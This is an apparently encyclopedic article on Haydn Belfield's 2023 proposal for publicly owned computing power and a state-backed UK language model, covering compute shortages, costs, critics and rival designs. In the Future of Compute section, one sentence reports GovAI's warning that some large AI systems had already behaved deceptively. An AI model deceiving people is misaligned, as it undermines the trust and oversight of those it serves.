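# Haydn Belfield's "Great British Cloud and BritGPT" proposal for UK public AI

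## The British debate on public computing power and a national language model in early 2023

"Great British Cloud" and "BritGPT" are two linked proposals for publicly backed artificial intelligence in the United Kingdom. Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, made them in 2023 through the campaign group Labour for the Long Term. Great British Cloud was to be computing power that the state would pay for and offer to chosen users. BritGPT was to be a state-backed large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Scientists, business people and politicians had already been pressing the government for versions of both since December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release.

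### What it takes to train a language model

A large language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment. Its predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In training, a computer runs a passage of text through the model, compares each prediction with the word that follows, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this across hundreds of billions of words. Developers can adapt the trained model to many different jobs, which is why they call such systems foundation models.

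A common rule of thumb is that training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each fragment of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and a trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²³ operations. *UK Exascale comes a big step closer*, from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre, gives the speed of ARCHER2, then Britain's most powerful public computer, as 19.5 petaflops, or 19.5 million billion operations a second. At that speed, training would take almost a year, even if the machine ran perfectly and did nothing else. Frontier, the leading American machine, would take about six days under the same conditions.

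The comparison is rough because those speeds refer to high-precision arithmetic, and training can use lower precision. Developers use accelerators, chips that do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. The usual kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, and in early 2023 the standard GPU for AI was Nvidia's A100. People in the field call this processing power "compute".

British researchers had very little of it. In the UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute* (2023), a five-member expert panel counted fewer than 1,000 A100s available to them, and set that stock beside what others had or had used:

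| Owner or project | Accelerators |
|---|---|
| British researchers, all public systems together | fewer than 1,000 A100s |
| BLOOM, a language model by French researchers | 384 A100s for four months |
| GLM-130B, by Chinese academics and a start-up | 768 A100s for more than two months |
| Perlmutter, a US public supercomputer | 6,000 A100s |
| OpenAI, 2020 | 10,000 GPUs on Microsoft's cloud |
| Leonardo, an EU public supercomputer in Italy | 14,000 A100s |
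| Meta, 2022 | 21,400 A100s |

Training BLOOM took roughly 1.1 million GPU-hours. In theory, 1,000 British A100s could have trained a model like it in about seven weeks, but the chips were spread across several facilities and already in use. DiRAC, a national service for theoretical research, was 120% oversubscribed, and Cambridge's CSD3 had allocated all its time six months ahead.

In one of the panel's cases, researchers at Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind had found a way to use neural networks to approximate the Schrödinger equation, which governs how molecules behave. They needed 850,000 GPU-hours. No British public machine could supply them, the industrial partners could not open their own systems, and commercial cloud services cost too much and lacked fast enough links between chips. The team used a German supercomputer instead.

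Almost all companies rented computing power from the cloud. The large American firms that owned the clouds were also building the leading models, so a British start-up that needed large-scale computing power generally had to make a deal with one of them. Wayve, a London self-driving car company, worked with Microsoft. Digital Catapult ran a scheme to help small firms find computing power and could have filled it ten times over.

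### The calls for a national model

The AI Council, a group of outside experts who advised ministers, was the first to make the case for a British model in writing. In a draft memo of December 2022, *The UK Large Language Models opportunity*, the Council urged the government to build "national and sovereign capability" in language models and warned that it otherwise risked "handing the keys to a strategically significant technology to overseas companies". ML@CL, a Cambridge machine-learning group that contributed to the work, lists a letter to the Science Minister in the same month.

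Participants in the debate used the word "sovereign" loosely. At a minimum, it meant AI that Britain could keep using and directing without another country's permission. They often did not specify whether that required a model built from scratch in Britain or only the skills and computers to build one if necessary.

Two members of the Council repeated the argument to MPs on 22 February 2023 (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). Adrian Joseph, chief data and AI officer at the telecoms company BT, described an "arms race" in which American and Chinese technology companies had been buying start-ups and expertise for ten or even twenty years. Joseph wanted "a national investment" in language models and thought Britain had the expertise, but that only the government could bring universities, start-ups and large companies together. Asked for a single request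 to ministers, Joseph said they should let British companies and sovereign capability develop, and warned that otherwise "we will have handed over control in a very significant way".

Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, had a more modest aim. She said Britain was not going to compete with Google and Microsoft, but "we absolutely need to develop a sovereign large language model capability". She gave the example of a model trained on National Health Service records, which would learn from data its builders could trust, whereas ChatGPT had learned from the open internet, including its errors and biases. She also asked whether Britain wanted to depend on foreign technology for something so powerful.

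These are separate arguments. Good data improves a model whoever owns it, so the first supports building specialised medical models but gives little reason for them to be British. The case for sovereignty rests on the second. Hall argued that without government backing, Britain would depend on American suppliers, as it already did for cloud computing. Hall did not think the backing had to be financial, telling the committee, "The money is out there." Joseph, who sat on the same Council, called for national investment.

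Sir Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, argued that university groups had done much of the original work in AI but risked being left behind because nobody had organised their access to compute. He wanted them to be able to "kick the tyres" of large models as thoroughly as the companies' own researchers could. This argument for scrutiny holds even if no British model reaches the market.

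Hugh Milward of Microsoft UK thought the origin of AI mattered less. He suggested that MPs look at the values of the companies developing it and regulate its uses wherever it came from. Microsoft had an obvious interest in that answer, having just invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, while BT, as a large British company, had an interest in the opposite one.

Reports of the hearing brought the idea to a wider audience. In *Could the UK build a national large language AI model*, Morrison opened with Joseph's call and cited Wu Dao, a model from the state-backed Beijing Academy of AI, as a sign that other countries had already started.

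On the same day, Tony Blair, a former Labour prime minister, and William Hague, a former Conservative leader, published a more ambitious version. In *A New National Purpose*, Blair and Hague (2023) called for "government-led development of sovereign general-purpose AI systems", with the supercomputers this would need, as a foundation for large parts of the public services. They meant the programme to survive a change of government.

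Blair and Hague argued that frontier AI research had come to resemble particle physics, in that it needed engineers, very large machines and billions of pounds in one place. In their view, scattered academic groups could not do this work, so talented people left for American companies or never entered academia. The knowledge then stayed inside those companies, and the state lacked the expertise to oversee the technology on the public's behalf. Blair and Hague also pointed to the loss of British firms. Google had bought DeepMind, and the German company BioNTech had just agreed to buy InstaDeep, a London-based AI start-up, for £562m.

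Joseph had apparently mentioned the same BioNTech deal to MPs that morning as a sign of British strength. Both readings are defensible, because foreign buyers pay such prices for good research, but the sale still moves control abroad. How worrying that is depends on whether ownership matters more than having the people and laboratories in the country, and much of the argument over sovereignty was about this question.

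### The Future of Compute Review

The government set up its compute review in June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and published the panel's conclusions on 6 March 2023. The chair, Zoubin Ghahramani, was a Cambridge professor and a vice-president of research at Google. AI was only one part of the review, which covered all large-scale computing, including weather forecasting and engineering.

The panel found that Britain had fallen from joint second with Japan in total supercomputing performance in 2005, behind the United States, to tenth by November 2022. ARCHER2 ranked 28th among individual machines, and Frontier was 56 times as powerful. British scientists could still use some European supercomputers, where one researcher had obtained six times the GPU time available in Britain. But many of those machines were due to close by 2027, and Britain had no right to use their successors.

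The panel's claim that Britain had 1.3% of the world's compute was often repeated in the debate. Blair and Hague had also used the figure, but described it more exactly as Britain's share of the combined power of the 500 supercomputers on a public ranking of the world's fastest. Many commercial AI clusters never appear on that list, so while the figure is decent evidence about public science, it is weak evidence of how much computing power a British company could rent.

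Two of the panel's ten recommendations relate directly to the later proposals. The first was to build an exascale computer, a machine able to do at least a billion billion calculations a second. The panel wanted it built in two stages, with at least 250 petaflops immediately, more than ten times ARCHER2's capacity, and the full machine by 2026. Frontier had cost about $600m, and the budget for Jupiter, Europe's first exascale machine, was €500m.

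The second was an AI Research Resource, a pool of at least 3,000 top-grade accelerators for academic and commercial users, to be in place by summer 2023. Because procurement is slow, the panel suggested renting from the cloud in the meantime. The figure of 3,000 was a judgement based on existing supply, foreign investment and the likely number of users. A BLOOM-sized project would have taken about a fortnight using the whole pool. The resource would have transformed academic research, but it would not have put Britain level with the leading companies. The panel's evidence included a suggestion from Anthropic, an American AI company, that the US public sector would need around 100,000 such chips to be truly competitive with private laboratories.

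The panel cited forecasts for earlier machines to show that compute repays its cost. A set of research supercomputers costing £466m was expected to bring between £3bn and £9.1bn in benefits, and a Met Office supercomputer was expected to bring about nine times its cost. These forecasts warrant some caution because they come from analyses made to support the investments. They also concern machines with established scientific users, so they are weak evidence about the return on a national chatbot.

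The panel's report did include the Alan Turing Institute's plan for a national model. The institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, wanted to build a "Turing Foundation Model" with government and industry, as a trusted system for the public sector and a project on which hundreds of doctoral students could train. The panel described the plan sympathetically but did not ask ministers to fund it in any of its ten recommendations. It advised buying the machines and letting researchers compete for time on them.

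The panel also touched on safety, suggesting that the government might want ethical oversight of compute-heavy research and might fund ways of monitoring how developers use large machines. GovAI (2023), a research centre on AI policy, raised stronger concerns in a response with several co-signatories. They warned that systems trained with very large amounts of compute tend to develop abilities that nobody predicted and that some had already behaved deceptively, so a state that funded such compute would contribute to the risk.

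### The Budget pledge and the name "BritGPT"

On 15 March 2023, nine days after the panel reported, the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, promised about £900m in the Budget. The Conversation's *Spring budget 2023 AI announcements hint at data grab behind the scenes* noted that the money would pay for both the exascale machine and the AI Research Resource, the panel's two main hardware requests. Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer* presented it as an attempt to make British developers more competitive.

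The Budget made the exascale investment "subject to the usual business case processes", a phrase that Times Higher Education's *The UK's lack of long-term vision on supercomputing does not compute* cited as typical of short-term planning. Nigel Toon, head of the British AI chip company Graphcore, wrote as though the money were settled in his *Open letter to the UK Prime Minister on investment in Exascale compute* of 31 March (Toon, 2023), which said "you committed £900m of funding". A later government cancelled the exascale machine. Others thought the plans too small from the start, and in June 2023 Blair and Hague asked for ten times the increase in compute that the government then envisaged.

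The Budget money was for computers, and climate scientists and drug designers had as strong a claim to use them as people training chatbots did. But alongside it the government also announced a taskforce to advance "UK sovereign capability in foundation models", including language models. The taskforce received its first £100m in April.

Journalists linked the computing investment with the idea of a national language model and called the result "BritGPT". The Decoder's *BritGPT* described the goal of the investment as creating large AI models suited to the country's culture and needs, and connected it to the evidence Joseph had given three weeks earlier. T0@st, a news editor at the hardware site TechPowerUp, was more careful, describing a "BritGPT" system as speculation alongside the government's phrase about sovereign capability. The press was therefore already using the name for something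 ministers had only partly promised before Belfield's report applied it to a specific proposal.

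## What Belfield proposed, why, and at what cost

### Belfield and Labour for the Long Term

Belfield came to computing policy from Labour politics and from research on global catastrophes. From 2016 he worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which studies dangers that could cause human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. CSER credits him with more than 30 publications, some on pandemics and climate change but most on the security implications of AI. He also advised the British, American and Singaporean governments.

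Before that he had been the first development director of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes using evidence to decide how to help others. He had then worked in Parliament for several Labour MPs, including one in the shadow cabinet. He told CSER in an interview that he had worked on two referendums, the 2015 general election and two leadership contests, and that "All of them went pretty disastrously for Labour!" He had also contributed to the party's policies and manifesto, so he knew how an outside proposal might reach a future government.

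Labour for the Long Term, the group that published Belfield's report, wanted Labour to give more weight to the long-term future. In a statement of its aims, it called for "social-democratic answers" to risks including climate change, pandemics, digital transformation and geopolitical tension. AI was one of its several interests. Labour was in opposition in 2023, so the group was writing for a future Labour government.

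### The compute fund of March 2023

Labour for the Long Term first asked for public computing power two months before Belfield's report, in papers for the National Policy Forum, the body through which Labour develops its programme. The papers, *Submissions to the 2023 National Policy Forum* (2023), covered AI, semiconductors, national resilience and pandemics. In the AI paper, the group proposed a "compute fund" to give free or subsidised computing power to researchers and civil society organisations if they worked on socially beneficial uses of AI, or on auditing, safety and security.

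The group argued that most academics, civil society groups and small firms could not afford to develop leading models, because training one took tens of millions of dollars and running it for the public took a lot of infrastructure. With their own computing power, it argued, unions and academics could scrutinise commercial systems and hold their makers to account. Small firms, cooperatives and unions could also build competing tools that raised productivity while preserving "autonomy and dignity at work".

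The group presented the fund as a way to shift power from technology companies to workers. It wanted Britain to keep its lead in AI ethics and safety research, but the AI paper otherwise contains little about national rivalry, which had dominated the evidence to MPs and the paper by Blair and Hague a few weeks earlier.

Testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Answering questions requires only the prediction step, which takes two operations per parameter for each word fragment. If an auditor tests a model with 100 billion parameters on 10,000 questions, and each question and answer totals 1,000 fragments, the test takes about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Training the same model on a trillion fragments takes 300,000 times as many. A modest fund could pay for a lot of testing, but a cooperative training a rival to ChatGPT could spend tens of millions of dollars on that project alone.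 Adapting an existing model would cost far less.

Computing power also does not give outsiders access to the internals of a commercial system. They can run a model on their own machines only if its developer has released it. They can send questions to a closed model and study the answers, which is useful but mostly uses the developer's computers. The fund would therefore have helped most with research on openly available models.

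The group named researchers and civil society organisations as the recipients but also promised benefits to small firms, which would require the fund to support commercial work. It did not specify whether the government would buy computers or rent time on other people's. It also gave no budget for computing, though it costed its pandemic proposal at 0.04% of GDP, or about £1.4bn a year. This omission suggests that the computing idea was still at an early stage.

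Alongside the fund, the group wanted the law to create demand for assurance, meaning audits and other independent checks. A Labour government could require developers to assess the likely effects of their systems, as drafts of the EU's AI Act did for fundamental rights and Canada already did for public agencies. It could make assurance a condition of sharing public data or of selling AI to the public sector. It could also advise companies on what to look for when buying AI, and offer prizes for better ways of assessing risk.

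The group thought the regulators who would have to enforce the rules were unevenly prepared. The Competition and Markets Authority had built up expertise over some years and Ofcom, the communications regulator, was expanding, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission had few resources for questions about AI. The group asked Labour, which had set up the commission when last in office, to give it more resources. The group also saw a business opportunity, since Britain exports services and has a strong audit industry.

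These proposals fit the fund better than the talk of competing with large technology companies. Auditors need some computing power, a legal reason for someone to hire them, and a regulator that will act on their findings. The group addressed all three needs but did not propose a right of access to the models.

### From a fund to a national cloud

Belfield's May 2023 report, *Great British Cloud and BritGPT*, called in its subtitle for an AI industrial strategy that would build on Britain's strengths. The full text was not available, so this section cannot give its costings or explain in detail who would have owned and used the cloud or what tasks the model would have performed. In March, the group had asked for a fund for researchers and civil society. Judging by the title, Belfield was now writing about industrial strategy and had added a national model.

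The Conservative government had promised about £900m for public supercomputers and given its foundation model taskforce £100m, so Labour could no longer stand out just by offering to pay for computing. Belfield was also talking to people outside his own party. Merali (2023), a former special adviser to the prime minister, thanked him among others for comments on a generative AI paper that the centre-right think tank Onward published the same month.

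The best guide to Belfield's reasoning is a long paper he co-wrote the following year, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024), which examined how governments could use computing power to influence the development of AI. Belfield was one of its three corresponding authors, and the paper cited his report when explaining why a country might want its own computing power. But it came out nine months after the report, and its 19 authors did not agree on every claim, so it cannot stand in for the proposal.

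Sastry and colleagues start from the premise that access to compute may matter to an economy as much as access to the internet and its undersea cables, and perhaps as much as energy. They argue that a country that relies on data centres abroad, or on foreign-owned ones at home, is therefore exposed to espionage, sabotage, price rises and political interference. For the last part of this argument, they cite Belfield's report and two earlier works.

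Public ownership would reduce some of these dangers more than others. A British public body would have no foreign shareholders, and could set its own prices and choose its own users. Spies and saboteurs could still attack its machines, and a state-run facility might attract more of them. The chips would still come from abroad. A few companies dominate their design and manufacture, and Sastry and colleagues pointed out that this lets a handful of countries decide who receives them. In its March paper on semiconductors, the group had asked Labour to support Britain's five chip clusters and explore a shared factory in South Wales, but a British cloud could not have waited for a domestic supply of advanced AI chips.

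How much this matters depends on what "sovereign" means. Sastry and colleagues noted that the word is used both for facilities located in a country and for those that are also domestically owned. They also cited a 2021 Cabinet Office document that distinguishes between owning a technology, collaborating on it and having access to it. An American company's data centre in Britain would be sovereign in the looser sense, but would not solve the problem of foreign ownership.

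A government can subsidise computing through a fund that gives researchers credits to spend with existing cloud companies. This needs no new institution, can start quickly and benefits from the companies' experience, but the money strengthens the largest providers. Sastry and colleagues thought this might suit the countries where those providers are based and leave others more vulnerable. They therefore considered the choice between a fund and a public cloud "especially stark" for countries other than the United States and China.

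Three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate the cloud market outside China. Sastry and colleagues listed Google DeepMind and Stability AI, both based in London, among the AI developers that belonged to one of these companies or partnered with one for computing power. Belfield had already worked on this concentration in *Compute and Antitrust*, a 2022 article with Shin-Shin Hua about what the AI hardware supply chain, from chip design to cloud services, meant for regulation.

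If the compute fund had been spent entirely on cloud credits, a policy meant to weaken large technology companies would have paid them. A publicly owned cloud avoids this, but the state has to buy and run the machines itself, and accept the delay and the risk of choosing the wrong ones.

### Who would get the computing power

A public cloud has to refuse some users because two projects cannot use the same chip at the same moment, whereas any number of people can copy software or a dataset. Sastry and colleagues concluded that open access would be a poor way to support beneficial projects, and that governments would need to decide which users to prioritise.

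They saw this as a chance to steer AI. A government could favour work on health, climate or education, which markets may underfund because the benefits go to people who do not pay for them. It could also favour defensive technologies, such as better cybersecurity, so that they arrive before the dangers they protect against, an approach researchers call differential technological development. The March fund applied the same idea on a small scale, with its preference for auditing, safety and security.

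Academics were obvious candidates. Their computing power had grown far more slowly than industry's, and Sastry and colleagues thought this was one reason many professors had left for companies, full-time or part-time. That left universities with fewer people to train doctoral students, and fewer researchers were free to check companies' claims about their products. Computing power alone would not bring professors back if companies also paid several times as much.

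The state could give researchers money instead of computing. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that many economists generally prefer cash because recipients know best what they need. A laboratory short of engineers would get little from a thousand extra chips, and the paper warns that computing power is useful only to people with the skills to use it. But a government can measure how much computing a project uses and cut it off if the project turns out to be dangerous, whereas money is harder to take back once a laboratory has spent it.

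That control matters only if officials use it. GovAI had warned in March that a state that paid for large training runs would add to the risks. Sastry and colleagues expected most academic and non-profit users to behave responsibly, but pointed out that badly supervised research funding in other fields had paid for unjustifiably risky work. They wanted oversight of subsidised users as well as commercial ones.

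They also worried that large investments in computing, with no information about their purpose, could alarm rival countries into investing too. Their example was the Cold War "missile gap", when exaggerated estimates of Soviet missile strength created pressure for a larger American programme. In a 2022 article, Belfield and Christian Ruhl had similarly urged policymakers to be wary of claims about new arms races. Belfield was therefore interested in national computing power but distrusted the language Joseph had used to MPs, and these positions are compatible if a country is open about what its computers are for.

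### What a state-backed model would add

Researchers who wanted governments to build AI soon noticed Belfield's report. Vincent, Bau and colleagues (2023), in *An Alternative to Regulation*, listed it among "early efforts to organize country-level ChatGPT-like systems" in Britain and Sweden. Their paper sets out a fuller case for a model like BritGPT, though the word "efforts" overstates Belfield's report, which was a briefing for an opposition party.

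Its subject is "public AI", meaning models that the public can use and that public bodies fund, supply and govern. A government might run a model as a public alternative to commercial services, create an agency like the National Health Service, or set up something like a library to help people use several models. In some of these arrangements the underlying model could come from a company or an open-source project, so Britain would not necessarily have to train a state-backed model from scratch.

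Vincent and colleagues argued that governments learn things by building AI that they cannot learn by regulating it from a distance. Blair and Hague had made a similar point about the state's lack of expertise. Vincent and colleagues also counted selecting contractors among governments' particular strengths, but a ministry that contracts out the training of a model will learn mostly about contracts, because the knowledge gained from building AI goes to whoever does the work.

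Their argument about research is stronger. Companies had come to publish very little about how their models worked, and outside scientists often could not examine the models' internals. A public model could be open to that kind of study, which would fill the gap left by the compute fund. But the findings would apply to commercial models only to the extent that they were built similarly, so BritGPT could have supported the science of auditing without replacing audits of ChatGPT.

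A public model might also protect businesses that depend on AI. Vincent and colleagues imagined an industry that processed medical text using one company's model, and that the company could disrupt by changing its policies. A public service would give such businesses a fallback, if it was good enough to use. Citizens could also have a say in how the service worked, through hearings or even a vote, whereas companies can ignore the public's advice.

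A government can control a cloud for longer than it can control a published model. Chips are physical objects, and their owner can refuse to let someone use them. A trained model is a set of numbers that anyone with a copy can run on suitable hardware. If Britain published BritGPT in full so that scientists could study it, the government could not later withdraw the model from people who misused it. Keeping the model private would preserve control but weaken the case for building it. Vincent and colleagues recognised this conflict between transparency and safety and suggested different degrees of openness.

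### What the costs would include

A fund, a cloud and a model need different kinds of budget. The government can make a fund any size and change the amount each year. A cloud requires a large upfront payment for chips and a building, then annual spending on electricity, maintenance and staff. For comparison, Sastry and colleagues put the cost of Fugaku, Japan's main public supercomputer, at nearly $1bn, although Japan built it mainly for general science.

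Sastry and colleagues wrote that training a leading system often cost tens of millions of dollars, the same range that the group had used in March. That is small beside the £900m in the Budget, but it covers only one training run, and a model in use needs computing power every time it answers a question. Sastry and colleagues reported that such use accounted for most AI computing worldwide, and cited an estimate of 90% for Amazon's cloud. A model for a few hundred researchers would have modest running costs, but one for the whole public sector could cost more to run than to train.

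Replacing the machines is the hardest cost to plan for. The computing power used to train notable models had been doubling about every six months, or quadrupling every year. The research pool that the government's expert panel recommended could have trained a model the size of BLOOM in about 15 days. At that rate of growth, an equally ambitious model two years later would have needed 16 times as much computing, or about eight months on the same machines. A model three years later would have taken more than two and a half years to train.

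Because newer chips do more work for the same money, spending would have had to rise steeply each year, but not fourfold. Sastry and colleagues cited a projection that, if the trends continued, training one leading model in 2032 would cost about 2.2% of America's GDP, similar to the annual cost of the Apollo programme. They doubted that anyone would spend so much unless the returns were immense. Promising to keep BritGPT level with the leading American systems would have committed the government to spending more every year, with no obvious end. It could have avoided most of this expense by building smaller, specialised models or adapting ones that others had released.

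## Objections and rival designs

Most critics of a national cloud and a national model started from this problem of cost. They argued against the general idea, usually the government's version of it, and did not name Belfield. The Economist's *How Britain can become an AI superpower* (2023), an editorial headlined "BritGPT" in print, used the name for an enthusiasm of Rishi Sunak, then prime minister. The critics' arguments still matter for Belfield's proposal, because a Labour government would have faced the same prices and competitors.

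### Whether Britain could build a competitive model

*Generative AI* (Glenster and Gilbert, 2023), a policy brief from three centres at Belfield's own university, Cambridge, called the hope of British leadership in foundation models "unrealistic". The government's planned supercomputer would not be running until 2026. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had no GPU clusters in Britain, so Stability AI, a British company, trained its models in the United States. Private money was also short, with $31bn of venture capital in Britain in 2022 against $235bn in America. British start-ups usually raised about £1m to build a first product and looked for more once they had customers. That approach does not work when the first product needs thousands of chips at $10,000 each.

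Glenster and Gilbert also doubted that leadership was worth having. Most developers had trained on the same open data, so none could easily keep an advantage, and Meta had just released Llama 2, a powerful model that other companies could use without paying to build one. They cited estimates that ChatGPT cost $40m a month to run, while OpenAI expected revenue of $200m for 2023, enough to cover only five months of those costs. But 2023 was the industry's first year of mass use, so these figures are poor evidence about later profits.

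Glenster and Gilbert wanted Britain to lead in applying other people's models, especially in finance, health and cybersecurity. A company that builds on an existing model pays its provider a small fee for each request, so its costs rise and fall with its sales, and it can switch providers. But they also thought a few dominant providers would probably emerge and raise their prices, in which case switching would offer little protection. Their advice would work much better if models became a cheap commodity than in the market they predicted.

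The best reply had appeared three months earlier, in Girolami and Wooldridge's *A sovereign AI capability for the UK* (2023). They accepted that building a British ChatGPT from scratch would be a huge undertaking. It would need about 100 highly paid researchers and developers, and hiring them all would realistically take two to three years. The computers would take six to 18 months to arrive, and suitable data would probably take two years to assemble. Training would take months more, and the first attempt might fail. They estimated that a model would be ready 18 months after launch at the earliest, and would cost more than the £100m that the government had given its taskforce.

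Girolami and Wooldridge still thought such a project would probably deliver something, because its team would gain experience of building foundation models, which British-owned companies lacked. Both worked at the Alan Turing Institute, which wanted to build a national model itself, so they had a stake in the answer. But their point is fair. Glenster and Gilbert give good reasons to think a British model would lose in the market, but a model that lost to ChatGPT could still have given the country people who knew how to build and inspect one, provided they did not all move to American companies.

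### Scale and upkeep

A separate difficulty is that European governments have struggled to build their own clouds, as Lehdonvirta (2023) described in *Behind AI, a massive infrastructure is changing geopolitics*, two months before Belfield's report. France launched a sovereign cloud project in 2009, never attracted many users, and shut it down in 2020. Its replacement, a "trusted cloud" run by the French companies Thales and Orange, relied on partnerships with Google and Microsoft, as did Germany's version.

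Lehdonvirta, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, suspected that a cloud has to be enormous to be viable. Amazon ran millions of servers and could divide the cost of security, administration and research among millions of customers. If keeping a cloud secure cost £10m a year, that would be £10 per machine for a cloud of a million machines, but more than £3,300 each for the 3,000 accelerators that the government's expert panel wanted. Amazon also spent around $25bn a year on computing, according to The Economist. At that rate, the £900m in Hunt's Budget would have lasted about 16 days. The editorial warned that the planned supercomputer might become a "white elephant".

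Lehdonvirta offered the argument as a working hypothesis and asked for more research. The French failure is strong evidence against a state cloud that has to win business customers from Amazon, because it must match Amazon's prices and long list of services. A facility that gives scientists free computing time does not have to compete in this way. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, drew on interviews with more than 20 policymakers and experts in several countries. It found that most researchers and start-ups mainly needed small clusters of GPUs, software and technical help. Older chips can do much of that work but cannot keep a national model level with the leading ones, so the objection is far more damaging to BritGPT than to a research cloud.

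Lehdonvirta saw two options for Britain. It could share a public cloud with countries such as France and Germany. The EU's supercomputing programme already works like this, with the EU paying half and its member states paying the other half. Or Britain could keep using American clouds and manage its dependence on them politically. Lehdonvirta noted that GCHQ and MI5, two of Britain's intelligence agencies, reportedly already stored secrets on Amazon's platform.

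### Renting instead of buying

Developers do not need to own GPUs, as Glenster and Gilbert pointed out, because cloud companies rent them by the hour. An opinion piece in Fortune (2024) put the cost of renting enough computing power to train Llama 2, about three million hours on A100 chips, at $15m to $20m, or between $5 and $7 an hour. At the same rate, the 1.1 million hours used to train the French model BLOOM would have cost $5.5m to $7.3m, a small fraction of the taskforce's £100m, which makes renting a strong option for a single training run.

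Renting looks much worse for machines in constant use. At those rates, a $10,000 chip earns back its purchase price in nine to 12 weeks. The owner must also pay for a building, electricity, networking and staff, but even if these made the total cost five times higher, a busy chip would pay for itself in about a year. British research machines had queues, so they would have been busy.

Data is another reason to put the machines in Britain, but a much weaker reason for the state to own them. Glenster and Gilbert thought that sending sensitive records abroad, including those of the NHS, was incompatible with British law. The Economist considered most worries about exporting data overdone, but conceded that the most sensitive data was often the most useful for training. It therefore wanted the government to persuade commercial providers to build more GPU clusters in Britain, chiefly by securing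 cheap and clean electricity.

Times Higher Education's *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing* defended public ownership on technical grounds after the exascale machine was cancelled. It argued that the many smaller machines in a cloud could not compete with "big iron", meaning very large single computers. This argument is reasonable for simulations in which processors must constantly exchange results, but weak for language models, since OpenAI had used 10,000 GPUs on Microsoft's cloud.

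### Who profits from public computing power

Critics on the left worried that a public cloud would enrich the companies it was supposed to weaken. Davies and Vipra saw this risk in state-owned AI computers as well as in vouchers for commercial clouds. A government that buys hardware only for AI has fewer suppliers to choose from, so it has less bargaining power and can end up paying more. In 2023 the supplier was almost always Nvidia, so Great British Cloud could have cut out Amazon's profit margin but not Nvidia's.

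Britain could also lose the benefits if a start-up trained its model on public machines and then sold itself to an American company. DeepMind sold itself to one without having had such help, and excluding it reduces Britain's share of citations in the top 100 recent AI papers from 7.2% to 1.9%. In a 2024 essay for the AI Now Institute, Davies argued that talk of an AI arms race offered "a fantasy of independence" to a sector that relied on Silicon Valley's money and infrastructure.

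Shearer and Davies (2026), in *Code Dependency*, made the same complaint about the Labour government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025. They thought the nationality of a company's owners mattered less than its drive for profit and market share. They argued that companies using public infrastructure should give something back, such as an ownership stake, access to their private datasets or the open release of their models.

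This is the best answer to the objection, though each condition has a drawback. A start-up that dislikes the terms can go to a commercial cloud provider. Google and Microsoft can use an openly released model as freely as anyone else. A stake would give the public part of the proceeds if a foreign company bought the firm, but would not stop the sale unless it came with a veto. Davies and Vipra also found that governments seldom asked for shares or profits in return for computing power, so there is little experience to learn from.

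Competition law could help, but ai@cam's *Refreshing the UK's strategic approach to AI* describes governments setting it aside when they fear it will put off foreign investors. Shearer and Davies also wanted Britain to be a "fast follower", waiting to see which advances were valuable and then reproducing them cheaply. They thought the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown this was possible. Despite their different politics, they are close to Glenster and Gilbert on competing at the frontier.

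### Rival designs

Blair and Hague published a larger programme for public AI in June 2023. Writing for the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, Axiotes and Bolland (2023) proposed a "British Compute Reserve". Girolami and Wooldridge compared building a model with adapting a company's. The Tony Blair Institute called for an open-source laboratory in *The UK Doesn't Need Its Own ChatGPT* (2026).

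| Design | Owner | Main users | Purpose | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute programme, 2023 | Mainly the state | Researchers and developers, with stricter conditions for larger users | AI leadership and safety research | Part of a science and technology budget on the scale of the HS2 railway |
| Model built from scratch, 2023 | Public sector, or a company protected from takeover | Public services and researchers | Skills and independence | More than £100m |
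| Adapted model, 2023 | A company owns the code; Britain supplies data and computers | Public services | A model suited to British needs | Probably under £100m |
| British Compute Reserve, 2023 | Private cloud companies | Government departments and nonprofits | Research and running AI services | Depends on how much cloud time the state commits to buy |
| Open-Source AI Lab, 2026 | The state | Departments, start-ups and researchers | Adapting open models and maintaining shared tools | No figure given |

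The think tank Onward chose the project name closest to Belfield's. Information Age reported that Onward wanted a "Great British GPT" to keep the country ahead in the global AI race.

Blair and Hague wanted an exascale machine within a year, as well as their tenfold increase in computing power. They calculated that under existing plans, the British state in 2026 would have only about as much computing power as it took to train GPT-4 in 2022, and would have to share it among many uses. Anyone who wanted a large amount would have to show that they would use it responsibly, which partly addresses GovAI's worry about the state paying for dangerous training runs. A national laboratory called Sentinel would test AI systems and advise regulators. Of all the designs, this one does the most to address the scale objection, which makes it expensive.

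Under the British Compute Reserve, the government would have committed in advance to buying time from approved cloud companies and then shared it out, without building anything. The reserve would have favoured the largest providers, as cloud credits do, and the state might also have paid for hours that nobody used. Axiotes and Bolland also wanted universities to use public supercomputers for safety research. Google's *How AI can bring new opportunity in the UK* called for a "National Research Cloud". Google sells cloud services, so it had an obvious interest in the proposal.

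The Tony Blair Institute later moved well away from Blair and Hague's call for government-led AI development. By July 2025 it was recommending energy and planning reforms to attract private data centres, and in March 2026 it called a sovereign ChatGPT "a mistake" because of the scale and capital required. The laboratory it proposed would grow out of i.AI, the government's in-house team for building AI tools. A small core staff and visiting fellows would adapt open models for health and science, write safety tools that departments could share, and help maintain the open software they all depended on.

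Such a laboratory would still need developers elsewhere to keep releasing good models. If the releases stopped, Britain could keep the copies it had already downloaded, but they would gradually fall behind newer models.

### Bargaining power instead of self-sufficiency

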